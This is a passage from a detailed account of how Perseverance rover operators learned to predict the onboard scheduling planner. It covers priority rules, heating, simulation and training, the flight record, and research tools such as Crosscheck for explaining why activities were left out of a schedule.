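More than 150 people had to learn how Perseverance's planner behaves while still running the rover the old way, with fixed master sequences. The engineers who built and introduced the planner have since described what operators needed to know, how the team prepared them, and what still surprised them.

### The rules an operator needs to know

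The planner adds activities to the schedule in order of priority, without looking ahead or revising earlier choices. It therefore chooses a time for higher-priority activities first, but they may run later than lower-priority ones. For example, a low-priority photograph can run at nine in the morning and a higher-priority drive at noon.

The resulting schedule is provisional. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the events that make the planner schedule again: a new plan takes over, the rover wakes up, an activity fails or misses its latest start, an activity ends well before or after its scheduled time, or a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake. Each round reschedules the remaining activities, so one that had a slot in the morning may have a different slot by noon, or none. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report between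 five and 55 rounds per sol. Between rounds, Plan Controller can start an activity early or delay it.

The planner also adds heating and wake periods that nobody on the team scheduled. Perseverance uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so it has to nap during the day, and the planner schedules the naps. Motors and instruments must be warm before they operate. Warming them takes longer in the morning cold, and two neighbouring activities that use the same heater can share the heating. Gaines calls heating "by far the most complicated part" of the planner. An operator who ignores heating will often mispredict start times, even if she understands the priorities.

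The wording of a dependency between two activities can determine whether the rover skips one because it skipped the other. Suppose the team wants photographs after a drive. If the plan requires the drive to have finished, the rover takes no photographs when the planner can't fit the drive in. The rover can still take them if the plan also accepts a drive that was never scheduled. Parjan and Gaines tested both versions on chains of four activities and found that the second stopped one missing activity from preventing the later ones.

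They also tested a counterintuitive rule for plans in which activity B may run only if activity X was not scheduled. If X is absent from the current plan and the previous two, the software treats this condition as false, so B doesn't run even though X was not scheduled. The ground tools offer fewer dependencies than the flight software accepts, which keeps most operators away from such cases.

Finally, a plan can hold up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only part of a long plan at a time. The remaining activities wait until places become free. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, with 20 activities and room for ten, the first schedule contained ten, the second added five, and the third added the last five. If an activity is missing from the first schedule of the sol, an analyst can't yet conclude that the planner rejected it.

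### How fifteen minutes can change the schedule

In this invented example, the rover has three tasks left after a drive. X has the highest priority, uses the arm for 60 minutes and can start as soon as the drive ends. Y has the second-highest priority, also needs the arm, uses 80 watt-hours and must start by 12:00. Z has the lowest priority, uses 60 watt-hours and doesn't need the arm. After X, the rover normally has 100 watt-hours to spare, enough for Y or Z but not both.

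| Drive ends | X starts | Y could start | Energy left after X (watt-hours) | What runs besides X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:50 | 10:50 | 11:50 | 100 | Y |
| 11:05 | 11:05 | 12:05 | 100 | Z |
| 10:50, but the arm is cold until 11:02 | 11:02 | 12:02 | 100 | Z |
| 10:50 | 10:50 | 11:50 | 70 | Z |

If the drive ends at 10:50, Y starts ten minutes before its deadline and leaves too little energy for Z. If the drive ends at 11:05, Y misses its deadline and the planner drops it. The 100 watt-hours are then still available, so the planner runs Z, even though it is less important. An operator who expects a late drive to make the planner drop the lowest-priority task would predict that it drops Z instead of Y.

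The last two rows give the same result for other reasons. The third row leaves out the small amount of energy that extra heating would use. An analyst who finds Z but not Y in the data can't tell from that alone whether the drive ran late, the arm was cold or the battery was low. She also needs the time the drive ended, the arm's temperature and the battery's charge.

Operators can act on this before they send the plan. When the drive ends at 11:05, Y and X would both fit if Y went first, but the planner places X first without checking whether Y will still fit. If X can wait, the team can rank Y above it. Otherwise, the team can set a cutoff that ends the drive in time for Y. The cutoff has to come before 11:00 because the rover runs a cleanup routine when it cuts an activity short. If the cleanup takes five minutes, the latest safe cutoff is 10:55.

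### Predicting a sol with simulations

A person cannot work out a full sol's schedule on paper. Since landing, Perseverance's team has used a ground scheduler called Copilot, which runs the same scheduling algorithm as the rover. It gives operators a likely schedule as they build the plan, and the Crosscheck tool shows why an activity did not fit.

A second program, SSim, tests the finished plan. *Simple Planner on Mars2020: Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers built it from modules of the real flight software. SSim starts from the rover's latest telemetry, produces a schedule, and then simulates the sol, including each time the planner reschedules. It has to predict the temperatures and battery charge that the rover measures. Its simulated activities also differ in length from the real ones, so it reschedules at different times. As a result,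 SSim can predict the wrong schedule even when it follows the planner's rules faithfully.

A display called SP Dashboard shows both the simulated schedules and those the rover sends back, so operators can follow each activity through the sol in the same form before and after the event. Another program makes a copy of the plan with the actual times filled in. The team had not needed such a copy under the old method, because the plan itself was a good enough record of what had happened and when.

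JPL's study of an imagined Neptune mission gave planners 10,000 simulations of one flyby. The Perseverance team first considered something similar. According to Hazelrig (2025), in the talk *Mars 2020 Simple Planner: Mission Systems Engineering*, the original idea was to "simulate the multiverse" and remove the bad outcomes before sending the plan. The team now simulates the most likely case instead and deals with real problems as they come up. Hazelrig explains that limits on timing, order and equipment leave few important ways for a sol to unfold. The team also doesn't write plans that branch into quite different days, so the rover won't drill a rock when the team expected it to drive.

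This saves time, which is sensible for a team with about six hours to write a plan, but it can miss a plan's fragility. In the example above, the most likely case might be a drive that ends at 10:50. A single simulation would show Y running, but not that a drive 15 minutes longer would keep Y from running. Chien's slides suggest that a model of how much each activity's length can vary would let the tools warn operators about fragile plans.

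### How the team prepared

The team began rehearsing more than a year before the planner took over on 5 October 2023.

| When | Exercise | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Runs on a test rover at JPL | Planned activities, ran them under the planner and, in November, used the results to plan again |
| February to May 2023 | Weekly science walkthroughs | Worked out with the instrument teams how observations would change |
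| April to September 2023 | Tabletop exercises | Wrote constraints, built plans for several sols and practised switching between the two methods |
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars | Gave the planner control for about 30 minutes, then across sleep and communication periods, then for a whole sol |
| July 2023 | Flight school | Taught seven live sessions to over 150 staff |
| August 2023 | Full rehearsal with the test rover | Ran the whole planning cycle with normal staffing and deadlines |

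Flight school had more than ten hours of material on the planner's basics, each part of the planning process, and anomalies. The team recorded the sessions for later recruits. According to Waldram, the tabletop exercises used only the ground scheduling tools, so participants learned to write a plan for the planner but not to read its results.

The August rehearsal covered both. Staff wrote a plan for one sol, the test rover carried it out, and they used the data it returned to plan the next. This let them see what the planner had done with their constraints without a mistake affecting the rover on Mars. The project had rarely if ever attempted a rehearsal of this size during an active mission, and staff had to fit it into days when they weren't planning for the real rover.

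The trials on Mars showed that the software worked on the real rover as it had in simulation, but they gave most operators little practice in predicting what it would do. The first two trials used dummy activities that moved no hardware, and only the third included real science and engineering work. Specialists wrote the plans well in advance and added them to the usual process.

The mission also adopted the new way of planning on 25 August 2023, six weeks before the planner took control, so operators could get used to it early. The planning tool let them enter time windows and dependencies while a master sequence still fixed the times.

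The planner's freedom then grew in two stages. In the first, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time but kept their order, which the team compares to an accordion. The tools enforced the order by automatically adding limits to every plan. Connell and colleagues say the extra development was worth it for building trust. In the second stage, which was complete by May 2024, the planner could also change the order and add optional activities. Having two stages spread out the learning, although the first may also have taught operators that the order never changes, a rule they then had to unlearn.

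For about the first six months, each shift also had access to an "OBP Chair", a specialist in the onboard planner (OBP) who checked the plan before uplink, examined the results, and produced the record of what had run. Other engineers then took over these duties. JPL's researchers recommend that future missions have an autonomy engineer to do similar work, but the role on Perseverance was designed to be temporary.

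It is hard to say how well this training worked. Waldram lists the objectives of the August rehearsal, including that staff understand what the planner does onboard and how to interpret the results, and marks all the training objectives as met. The talk gives no test scores and does not explain how anyone judged understanding. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied had also completed their training, but a simulator revealed gaps in their knowledge. In a systems-engineering talk, Hazelrig is more cautious about the value of lessons. Hazelrig reports that a seminar was enough for simple ideas, but harder ones also needed extra automation in the tools, and full trust came only after the leads had time to watch the planner work.

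### What still surprised operators

Experienced operators expected the planner to be cleverer than it is. It doesn't search for the schedule that uses the least energy, as a person might by grouping the activities that need a heater or letting the rover sleep until the afternoon. The systems-engineering talk warns that operators might be surprised by how "dumb" the planner is, and reports that trainers told them to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity would start at the earliest time they had allowed, even when that wastes energy. The developers also added a function to the ground tools that adjusts the time windows to save energy, so the planner's simple rule produces a better schedule.

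Optional activities surprised people by running more often than operators might reasonably expect. The team marks an activity as optional if it would like to have it but can do without it, and the ground energy model leaves these activities out. They still tend to run, even when the ground model shows no energy for them. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, from sol 1319 on, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's activities. A scientist responded that "optional" was "our friend" after one of them, a movie of dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching them.

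The cause is a persistent error in the ground model's predictions of battery charge. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone et al., 2025) compares predicted and actual charge over the planner's first year. The model regularly showed the battery falling to the lowest level the team would accept, but the actual charge never came within 12 percentage points of that level. In many weekend plans, the gap reached 30 points or more by the third sol. Of 45 weekend plans, only one ended with the battery below 80%, and 35 ended with it above 90%.

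An operator can learn to correct for an error that is always in the same direction, and the developers advise showing people such biases so that they can take them into account. The planning process can't correct for it as easily, because the ground model still limits what the team may put in a plan. As a result, about half of the energy the planner saved in its first year was wasted. When the battery is nearly full, the planner uses up some of this surplus by keeping the rover's computer awake, so an analyst looking at the data may find the rover awake for no obvious reason.

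Heating caused the most trouble. To fit the planner into the existing software and hardware, its developers used workarounds that reduced the safety margins on heating, sometimes below zero. Operators couldn't see these margins, so the rover could seem to disobey "the laws of physics from time to time", according to the systems-engineering talk. The mission also had three models of the rover's power that did not agree. In terms of Woods and Sarter's three conditions, the rover acted without an immediate command, and its operators had a gap in their understanding that they could not fill from their displays.

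According to the same talk, these failures can shake experienced operators more than ordinary command errors do, because they are harder to recognise and fix. The resulting sense of helplessness is "only tolerated by the weight of benefit". But both talks rely on what developers remember and chose to mention, and neither includes a count of how often operators were surprised.

### What operators now do differently

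Operators used to protect an important activity by adding spare time before it. That helps less with the planner, which starts the next activity as soon as it can, so operators now set cutoffs on the earlier activities instead, like the 10:55 cutoff above. In Chien's example, the rover takes photographs before a drive that has a latest start time, and a cutoff on the photographs stops them from running so long that the rover loses the drive.

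A heated activity with little leeway in its start time needs a different kind of protection. If the rover is colder than predicted, warming takes longer and delays the start, so the activity may miss its window. The planning tool now looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of leeway and adds a non-science helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The helper makes the planner wake the rover and start heating sooner, which uses more energy but leaves time for slower warming. In the third row of the earlier table, a helper could have warmed the arm by 10:50 and saved Y.

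At first, operators managed these fragile activities by hand, which was tedious. The alternative was to teach the whole team how the flight software handles heating, but the systems-engineering talk calls training everyone to apply that knowledge consistently a "nightmare". The developers decided to automate the work so that operators wouldn't have to study the software.

Perseverance's experience qualifies the argument that operators should learn a planner's rules. The team taught operators the rules about priority, time windows and early starts, which are short and apply to every plan. The heating rules are long and full of exceptions, so the team built a tool that makes the outcome less sensitive to them. Operators then have less to predict, but someone still has to know the relevant rule, because the tool's effect appears in the returned data as an early wake-up that no scientist requested.

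Other changes came from operators who understood the planner well enough to take advantage of its behavior. On sols 1002 and 1226, the rover's drivers ended a drive by turning the rover so that the morning sun would warm its motors. They knew that warmer motors would let the planner start the next drive sooner. The rover's heading can shift the time when the motors stop needing heat by several hours.

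Operators also became bolder, because a failed activity now wastes less energy. When attempts to collect a rock sample failed on sols 942 and 947, the planner cancelled the heating and waking time that the rest of the work would have needed. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours in each plan, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again without first using a sol to recharge. In the three-sol weekend plan that began on sol 949, the rover finished the sample and also drove more than 300 metres. On sol 1003 the team planned a weekend drive that could have covered nearly 800 metres. A fault ended the drive early, but Verma and colleagues argue that the energy saved after such a failure helps to justify the attempt.

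Scientists' requests changed too. When the planning tool combined several observations into one onboard activity, it at first allowed only times that suited all of them, because the developers feared breaking a promise to an instrument team. The teams found this too strict and accepted a looser rule that was easier to use and should still meet their wishes 99% of the time.

### The flight record

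According to Chien, the planner executed 384 plans covering 656 sols between 5 October 2023 and 25 September 2025. It went through 10,688 rounds of scheduling and ran 11,864 activities that the team had requested. The rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores in that time. No anomaly forced the team back to its old method, master sequences, but the team did use them when the Sun came between Earth and Mars in November 2023, and it still uses them for software updates and for planning in safe mode.

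The team had decided in advance what would make it stop using the planner. One reason would have been planning shifts that repeatedly lasted eight hours or more for a single sol. Another would have been heating trouble; the team wrote in its list of criteria that it would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". Heating problems did occur over the following year and a half, but the team kept using the planner, partly because people were willing to accept the trouble once they had seen the benefits.

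JPL staff report problems on a form called an ISA, for "incident, surprise, anomaly". According to the rollout talk, 25 of the mission's 159 reports by March 2025 were connected with the new system. The 25 cover everything that had changed, on the ground as well as on the rover, and staff caught far more of the problems on the ground than in flight. Six reports concerned activities that failed. The talk attributes three and a half of these to errors in the heating data that the team sends to the rover, one and a half to the planner's flight software, and one to a ground tool. Gaines counts five reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. In two of these cases, the rover lost an activity. In some other cases, an activity ran later than expected.

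These figures are good evidence that the planner is safe and useful. Chien goes further, saying that the small number of anomalies validates operators' trust in it. But all the figures come from people who built or run the system, and a low number of anomalies doesn't show that operators knew what the planner would do.

On sol 1250, close to the coldest time of the year, the motors in the rover's wrist took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than the ground models or any earlier experience had suggested. Under the old method, the arm would have tried to move on schedule and stopped with a fault, as happened in eight similar cases between sols 142 and 777. Instead, the planner waited. The later activities had enough leeway, so the arm work and a drive both went ahead and no activity failed. As a planner gets better at handling unexpected conditions, fewer of its operators' wrong predictions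 will show up as anomalies.

To measure surprise, the mission would need to record what operators expected before the data arrived and compare it with what the rover did. The tools already provide most of the data by saving the simulated schedule and reconstructing the real one, but comparing the two schedules would measure the simulator's accuracy. Operators would still have to write down their own predictions, including which activities they thought might drop out of the schedule.

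The people making those predictions have also changed. In a 2026 paper that covers the mission up to December 2025, Maimone and colleagues don't update the planner's record, but they report that 25 members of the robotic operations team, 53.2% of the team, left in about 15 months. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them. Newcomers can watch the flight school recordings, but they did not take part in the rehearsals or see the mission give the planner more freedom in stages.

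## Explaining a planner's decisions to its operators

An operator who joined Perseverance's team after the rehearsals can still use the ground tools to find out why an activity is missing from her plan. Researchers have built several kinds of software to explain a planner's decisions, some for rovers or satellites and some for planners in general. The kind an operator needs depends on what she wants to know and whether the spacecraft has already acted.

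### Four questions about one schedule

In the earlier example, a rover's drive ends at 11:05 instead of 10:50. Task X then uses the arm for an hour. Task Y also needs the arm but must start by 12:00, so the planner drops it and runs the less important task Z. An operator might ask four questions about this result.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why this? (Why did Z run?) | The rover had 100 watt-hours to spare after X. Z needed 60, and the planner had already dropped Y. |
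| Why not that? (Why didn't Y run?) | X kept the arm busy until 12:05, five minutes after Y's latest start. |
| Why now? (Why did X start at 11:05?) | X could start as soon as the drive ended, and the planner uses the earliest time available. |
| What change would alter the result? | Ending the drive by 11:00, letting Y start as late as 12:05, or ranking Y above X. |

An operator who learns only that Z fitted the remaining energy still doesn't know how to get Y into the next plan.

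The third question has more than one good answer. X started at 11:05 rather than 10:50 because the drive ran late, and rather than noon because the planner uses the earliest time it can. Both are contrastive explanations, which answer "why this rather than that?" by identifying what would have had to differ for the alternative to happen. A tool can't give the right one unless it has some way to determine which alternative the operator has in mind.

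JPL found that "why" means different things to people in different roles. A scientist who asks why something is missing from the plan probably wants to know how to include it next time. A power engineer might want to know why the battery holds more charge than she predicted, and an autonomy engineer might want to know whether the planner followed its rules.

### Before uplink and after downlink

Before uplink, the operator is asking about a predicted schedule, which she can still correct. All the inputs are on a computer on Earth, so a tool can change one and rerun the scheduler. After downlink, she is asking about a schedule that has already been carried out, and someone first has to establish what information the planner had when it made its choice.

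An explanation generated before uplink can therefore miss the reason an activity is later left out. In the example, the ground scheduler uses a predicted drive end of 10:50 and places Y, so there is no failure to explain. After downlink, the analyst has to find out from the returned data whether a late drive, a cold arm or a low battery kept Y out.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues propose estimating missing data with a factor graph, a network that links each unknown quantity to the measurements related to it and to its own earlier and later values. If a magnetometer reading jumps, for example, the software can compare two hypotheses, that the magnetic field changed and that the reading is faulty, and favour the one that better fits the rest of the data. This gives the analyst a probable explanation, but not a record of the information the planner had. Castano, Rossi and colleagues also suggest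 that spacecraft send back compact snapshots of the planner's state, which would replace some of the inference with data.

The choice of planner affects how well its decisions can be explained. If a planner explicitly works towards goals, engineers can draw a diagram that connects each goal to the actions serving it, and operators can read the reasons from that. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues say that this works poorly for planners built on rules of thumb. For those, they suggest running the exact flight code on the ground, which reproduces the decisions more faithfully but is much harder to interpret. Perseverance's planner is built on rules of thumb. Its explanation tool, Crosscheck, identifies reasons by running the scheduling code repeatedly and finding where the result changes.

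### How Crosscheck finds a conflict

Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) described Crosscheck in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, a few months before the rover landed. They pointed out that if the scheduler puts an activity at a bad time, a person can usually look at the schedule and see which constraint she forgot to enter. She has much less evidence to work from when the scheduler leaves an activity out.

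The planner never revises a choice because it gets only part of a slow processor's time, and a single run could take 60 seconds, by a conservative estimate, even without reconsidering earlier choices. The ground scheduler follows the same procedure so that the team can prepare for the planner. Because neither revises its choices, an activity's place in the priority order can decide whether it fits. Crosscheck first looks for the place at which the activity stops fitting.

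Suppose the scheduler has failed to place the eighth activity in the order. Crosscheck moves it up and tries again, halving the remaining possibilities each time:

1. It schedules the activity right after the first three. The activity fits.
2. It schedules the activity after the first five. The activity fails.
3. It schedules the activity after the first four. The activity fits.

The fifth activity is therefore the one that first blocks the eighth. This binary search needed three runs of the scheduler, and would need at most seven for the last activity in a plan of 100. The operator also learns that changing the sixth or seventh activity can't help until she has dealt with the fifth. One of them might then also block the eighth, and using Crosscheck again would show her that.

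A binary search gives the right answer only if an activity that fails at one place in the order also fails at every later place. This is usually true here, because the scheduler never moves what it has already placed, and each added activity normally leaves less time and energy. But an added activity can also make another one possible. For example, an activity that needs the drill stowed can't run until an earlier one has stowed it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that might satisfy it. Shared heating could in principle cause a similar problem, since an activity needs less energy if a neighbouring activity has already warmed the arm.

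Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that conflict. It sorts them into seven types:

- the times at which the activity may start
- other activities that have to finish first
- equipment that only one activity can use at a time, such as the arm
- the state the rover has to be in
- the state the activity leaves the rover in
- data volume
- radio contacts with orbiters

For each type of constraint, the method works out the intervals in which the activity could run. It checks whether any type allows no time, then whether any two have no time in common, then any three, and so on. It stops at the first size where it finds a conflict. All smaller combinations have passed by then, so every constraint in the reported conflict is necessary to it.

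The number of combinations doubles with each type added, so *n* types have 2ⁿ combinations. Crosscheck repeats some of the work for each one, so in the worst case the number of steps grows in proportion to *n*·2ⁿ. Seven types take about 900 steps, which is trivial for a modern computer, but thirty would take about 32 billion. Agrawal and colleagues found that conflicts in realistic plans involved at most three constraints. With seven types, Crosscheck can cover every set of up to three by checking 63 combinations. They mention a more efficient algorithm called QuickXplain, but this calculation wasn't slowing Crosscheck down.

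Conflicts are likely to be small for a mathematical reason. If every constraint allows one unbroken interval, two constraints are always enough to explain a failure: the one whose interval begins last and the one whose interval ends first. A conflict that takes three constraints to explain can occur only if at least one of them has a gap in its allowed times. For example, a short activity might have to start by 10:35, use an arm that is free only from 10:25 onward, and avoid a radio contact from 10:20 to 10:40. Any two of these constraints can be met together, but not all three.

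### A worked conflict

Suppose the eighth activity may start between 10:00 and 10:40. Its prerequisite ends at 10:30, and the fifth activity uses the arm until 10:45. Each constraint by itself allows some start time, so Crosscheck checks them in pairs next.

| Pair of constraints | Start times that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Start window and prerequisite | 10:30 to 10:40 |
| Prerequisite and arm | 10:45 or later |
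| Start window and arm | **None** |

The activity must start between 10:00 and 10:40, but the arm is not free until 10:45. The prerequisite does not cause this conflict, although an operator might suspect it because it rules out the first 30 minutes of the window. If she shortened the prerequisite to end at 10:10, the activity still would not fit. It would fit if she allowed it to start at 10:45, or if the arm became free by 10:40.

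Crosscheck shows the conflict in a note, and the operator has to work out the repair. In 2020, explicitly suggested repairs were still future work. Operators also know which constraints can realistically change. For example, a science planner can often widen an activity's start window, but she can't drop the arm requirement from an activity that uses the arm.

An activity can pass all these checks and still fail to be scheduled, because the scheduler also needs enough energy, time to warm the equipment, and a period when the rover is awake. Crosscheck lists why the activity failed at each start time the scheduler tried. An energy shortage usually has no single cause, so the operator can click on a point in the energy graph to see what had used energy by then, with the largest users first. In one display that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, the two largest uses are warming the drive motors,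 at about 232 watt-hours, and warming the arm, at about 162 watt-hours.

The energy list could also mislead her because it included everything up to the chosen time, even activities from before the battery was last full. Cutting one of those activities wouldn't help, since the battery had filled up anyway. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove these entries.

### What users said about Crosscheck

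During development, the intended users met weekly to build plans, run them through the ground scheduler and diagnose failures with Crosscheck. Agrawal and colleagues report that the users gave positive feedback and could usually tell what to change just from the notes on the failed activities. The intervals gave them more detail about how to adjust a start window.

People without a background in scheduling found some of the display hard to understand. For instance, they did not know the term "valid intervals", and they needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority to understand everything on the screen. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need further in-depth training. Users of an explanation tool therefore still need to learn the planner's rules, because the explanations partly rely on them.

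The developers collected this feedback themselves and report no success rate or comparison with people who worked without Crosscheck. The sessions also took place before anyone had used the tool on a working rover. Crosscheck stayed in use, and by 2025 Connell and colleagues were presenting it as the way to find out on the ground, instead of on Mars, that an activity will not fit. They also say that gaining agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software, and that more capable software isn't always better because it can increase operators' mental load.

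The JPL study of an imagined Neptune mission also suggests that operators prefer simple displays. The autonomy engineer did almost all the analysis with a timeline, short warning messages and a resource graph, and participants made less use of a diagram of the links between tasks. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues think this was because the plan was simple, and that operators may need the diagram for harder plans.

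Even a correct note from Crosscheck can leave out something important. Suppose the ground scheduler predicts that the drive will end at 11:05 and can't place Y. Crosscheck would report that Y's start window conflicts with the arm. This is true of the schedule the planner built, but both arm tasks would fit if Y went first. The note explains why this attempt failed, but an operator could easily read it as proof that no schedule can include both tasks.

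### Letting operators try the alternative

Another approach is to let the operator try out the schedule she expected. MAPGEN, a planning tool for the earlier Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, offered a simple form of this. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it tracked how far each activity could move, and a user could drag an activity along the timeline to see its earliest and latest allowed starts. But MAPGEN did not explicitly show why the planner had not produced the result she wanted.

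In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) answer such questions by making the planner follow the user's suggestion. In one example, a plan for two rovers has the first one collect a rock sample. They removed that action from the first rover's options and had the planner try again. They then required the first rover to do something, but the new plan showed only that the planner could find no useful work for it, not why. Finally, they counted only actions that achieve a goal. The planner could not find a plan, so they concluded that collecting this sample was the only task the first rover could perform. Reaching an answer that would satisfy a person took several rounds of questions, and they had to turn each question into a change to the planning problem.

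*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) turns this into a general tool. The user chooses a different action at some point in the plan, and the software generates new plans from there and compares their costs with the original's. It justifies the original plan by showing that the plan the user expected is no better.

Perseverance's planner would sometimes produce the worse schedule in this comparison. If an operator tried Y before X, she would get a schedule with both arm tasks, which is better than the planner's. The explanation would then be that the planner never evaluated that schedule. This is useful to know before uplink, when she can still change the priorities. A tool designed on the assumption that the planner's choice is best would hide the problem from her.

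### Correcting the operator's model

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an explanation should repair the user's mental model, an approach they called model reconciliation. A plan that is best according to the planner's model of the task may look wrong according to the user's. The software compares the two models and looks for a small set of corrections to the user's model that would make the plan look right. This resembles Rushby's comparison of pilot and autopilot, except that the result is an explanation for the operator instead of a flaw to fix in the machine.

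The earlier three-activity planner shows how this could work. With 85 watt-hours, it scheduled the drive and the weather reading, while the operator expected only the drive. To correct that expectation, it is enough to tell the operator that when an activity doesn't fit, the planner skips it and tries the next.

The shortest explanation of one surprise may do little to prevent the next, though, because it can leave other mistakes in place. Suppose she also believes that the panorama needs 50 watt-hours instead of 40. With 85 available, this error makes no difference, so the explanation can omit it. With 95, she would expect the drive and the weather reading, but the planner would schedule the drive and the panorama.

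The software also needs information about what the operator believes. Rushby and Javaux faced the same difficulty with pilots. Operators could enter the schedule they expected into a ground tool, but different false beliefs might produce the same expectation.

In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) write that software based on an explicit model, such as a planner, is arguably easier to explain than a system that learned its behavior from data. A planner's priorities, time limits and energy requirements are written down, so a tool can compare them with what an operator believes they are.

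Most explanation tools respond only when asked, and by then the user may already have been surprised. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) argue that software should anticipate the surprise and explain itself first, so that people don't mistake sound behavior for a fault and lose trust in the system. For a spacecraft, the explanation would have to come before uplink. The rover's plan might carry a warning that if the drive ends after 11:00, the planner will drop Y and run Z. An analyst who later found Z in the data would know to check when the drive ended. Choosing the warnings is difficult because a sol with dozens of activities can depart from its predicted schedule in many ways, and operators won't read a list of them all.

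### Explanations taken from the solver

Some planners choose the schedule with the highest total value instead of working down a list, so Crosscheck's search through the priority order would not explain their choices. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) of Serana AI describes a method for explaining this kind of planner, which decides what images a group of Earth observation satellites should take and when to send them down.

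When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out an image order, the software forces that order in and solves the problem again. If a schedule exists, the explanation lists which other orders would drop out and how much value the schedule would lose. If no schedule exists, the software removes the constraints one at a time. It discards a constraint for good if the problem is still impossible without it, and puts it back if the problem becomes possible. The remaining constraints together block the order, but would not if any one of them were taken out of the set. Khan calls this set a certificate, because anyone can check it against the planner's model.

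To explain why the schedule includes an order, the software identifies the limits that constrain the order and tests the effect of replacing it with a competing one. To answer a what-if question, it looks for the smallest change the operator can make, such as accepting a cloudier image or booking another ground-station contact. It then solves the full problem again to check that the change works.

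Khan tested the method on a constructed case with three radar satellites, ten orders and one ground station on Svalbard. Two of the satellites never came within reach of the station. The third did, but it started with 1.6 gigabytes of free storage, and each order needed 1.8. The planner scheduled one order and left out two because others were worth more. The measurements cover the remaining seven, which were impossible to schedule.

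| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited constraints that passed every check | 15 of 15 |
| Orders that became possible after a repair based on the explanation | 7 of 7 |
| Constraints per explanation | 2.1 on average, 3 at most |
| Explanations from eight runs with different random seeds | Identical |
| Time to produce all seven explanations | 0.44 seconds |

Khan compared this with a simpler explainer that inspects the finished schedule without using the solver. For two of the seven orders, the simpler explainer cited both the missing ground contact and the lack of storage, although storage was the only obstacle. An operator who booked another contact would have paid for it and gained nothing.

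The simpler explainer also gave an incomplete answer for all three orders that had two obstacles: too little storage on one satellite and no ground contact on the others. It mentioned only the missing contact. Khan considers this the more serious failure. But by Khan's account, removing either obstacle would have made these orders possible, so an operator could still have fixed them by arranging a ground contact. The operator would have missed the other option, finding another 0.2 gigabytes of storage, which might have been easier.

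These results show that the method works as designed on one small problem. Khan acknowledges that the algorithm guarantees some of the results, including the identical explanations. Khan also wrote the simpler explainer and used the certificates as the correct answers when scoring it. In separate tests with artificial problems, the method slowed as the number of orders grew. With 200 orders and ten satellites, each explanation took 11.3 seconds and the full set took 14 minutes.

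A certificate is only as accurate as the planner's model. Perseverance's ground energy model is pessimistic, so a tool could faithfully explain that an optional activity would fail for lack of energy, and the rover might still run it.

### Whether explanations improve prediction

Agrawal and colleagues say that Crosscheck helps users build a model of how the scheduler behaves. Connell and colleagues likewise list it among the tools that make the rover's behavior more predictable. This is plausible, since an operator who has seen many failures traced to a busy arm may start to notice such conflicts before she runs the scheduler. But she might stop thinking about the rules because the tool will find the conflict for her, and only measurement can settle which happens.

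Research on planning tools has mostly not examined what people learn from explanations. In *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems*, Cortellessa and Cesta, who also worked on planning software for Europe's Mars Express orbiter, report experiments on people solving scheduling problems with a computer. They studied when people leave a problem to the software, when they turn to its explanations, and whether experts and non-experts differ. Those choices show the demand for explanations, but a person can request one and learn nothing from it.

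| Work | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Users' opinions, and whether they could find a repair with Crosscheck's notes in front of them |
| Castano, Vaquero and colleagues | How six participants used mock-up tools, and their trust in the spacecraft's decisions |
| *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems* | People's choice of strategy and their use of explanations |
| Khan | Correctness and speed of the explanations, without any users |

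None of these measured whether explanations made operators better at predicting a planner. The Crosscheck sessions came closest, since users had to predict that the activity would fit after the repair they chose, but they could see the conflict when they chose. An operator who wants to know what the rover will do if a drive runs late has to predict a new plan with no note to read, which is a different skill.

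People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for this measurement. In an experiment outside spaceflight, people had to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. Those who received explanations they could act on did better on objective tests of their mental model than those who received empty explanations or none, but people rated the empty explanations as highly as the useful ones. This is evidence that a good explanation can improve a mental model, at least for a simpler system than a rover.

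A similar test for Perseverance would be fairly easy to arrange. One group of new operators could learn with Crosscheck's full notes and another with only a message that the activity did not fit. Both groups would then predict, without explanations, which activities the scheduler would drop from unfamiliar plans if the drive ran 15 minutes late. The developers could get the correct answers by running the scheduler.

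## How rover teams build a shared understanding of their rover

An explanation tool helps one operator at a time, but nobody on a rover team predicts a whole sol alone. A scientist knows what a photograph should show, a robotics engineer knows whether the arm can reach the rock, and a power engineer knows whether the battery can run both the camera and the arm. Each can be right about her own part and the rover can still surprise the team. In the earlier heater example, one engineer might know that an instrument needs warming, and another might know that fault protection switches off the camera when power is short. If they don't tell each other, the scientist who needs the camera loses her pictures.

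### Common ground and partial models

Common ground is the knowledge that partners in a task share and know they share. Knowing what is shared matters because people plan around what they think their colleagues know. If an engineer assumes the drivers have heard about a weak wheel, she won't mention it, and they may plan a drive that is too hard for the wheel.

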